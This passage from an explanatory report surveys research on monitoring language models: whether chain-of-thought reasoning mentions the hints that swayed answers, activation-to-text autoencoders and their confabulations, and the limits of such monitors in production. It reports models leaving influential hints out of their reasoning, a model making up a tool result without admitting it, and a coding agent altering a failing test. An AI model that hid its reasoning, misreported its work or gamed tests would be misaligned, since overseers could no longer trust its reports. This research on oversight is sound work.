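Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need to know of something that influenced the answer and check whether the chain of thought includes it.

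In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that gave away an answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. A user who read the reasoning would usually have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

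These models are now old, and using a hint takes little thought. On a harder problem, a model may have to write out the steps to solve it, which ties the text more closely to the answer. That tie may be weakening as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

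Users may not see an agent's full reasoning. Only 11.5 percent of the SWE-chat sessions contained any text recorded as thinking. The median length of these passages was 40 characters, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this as a sign that they are summaries. A panel that displayed such a passage as the agent's reasoning would leave out most of what the model wrote, as well as any reasoning it did not write down.

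### Translating activations into text

Some researchers try to read a model's activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to turn activations into text and the other to turn that text back into activations.

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation, h, at one point in the text and one layer of the network.
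2. The first copy receives h and writes a description of it.
3. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Its result is ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

`FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²`

Here h̄ is the average activation, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The score is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

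This score shows that the descriptions carry information about the activations, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true. The researchers first train the copies on ordinary summaries of text to keep the descriptions readable.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot. The line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and turned the edited text back into an activation. They used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations. About half the time, the model then replaced "rabbit" in its rhyme, usually with "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the description reflected something that influenced the second line.

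Descriptions can also help researchers find the cause of a problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it suspected the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The descriptions often contain false details, however. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text. A user who glanced at one description on a panel could not check for this recurrence. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that further training makes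 the descriptions more useful for predicting behavior but also adds more unsupported details. The paper proposes a training method that limits this increase while keeping most of the benefit.

### What the translations can and cannot reveal

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on tasks closer to checking an agent's honesty. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, clerical jobs it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest the model internally represented the result as fake. A user who saw such a phrase beside a confident report would have good reason to look at the log. The results varied greatly between training runs, so Bazzani and Mossing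 did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could reveal why a model had given a wrong answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen's answer changed when they removed the square, the square had influenced it. Another language model read a description of Qwen's activations and judged whether the square had influenced the answer. Its judgements improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not in the next 400, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests did not help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the square.

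*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a similar limit. In its tests, a language model predicted whether a change to the prompt would change another model's behavior. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. The descriptions of the activations often mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that mattered, but rarely connected them. When the change did affect behavior, a description stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also argues that these translations identify what is in an activation without explaining the behavior.

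If a description of the coding agent's activations includes "failing test" just before the agent changes the test, it shows that the agent was processing information about the failure, but not whether it would have made the change if the test had been passing. This is a serious gap for a supervisor. With Debrief, a user could answer that kind of question about a simulated pilot by rerunning the decision.

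Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of neural networks, has shifted from trying to explain them completely to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that the company runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Their output is safer to use as a reason to investigate an action than as a reason to approve one, because a false alarm takes some time to check, whereas a harmless-sounding description could lead a user to accept a bad decision.
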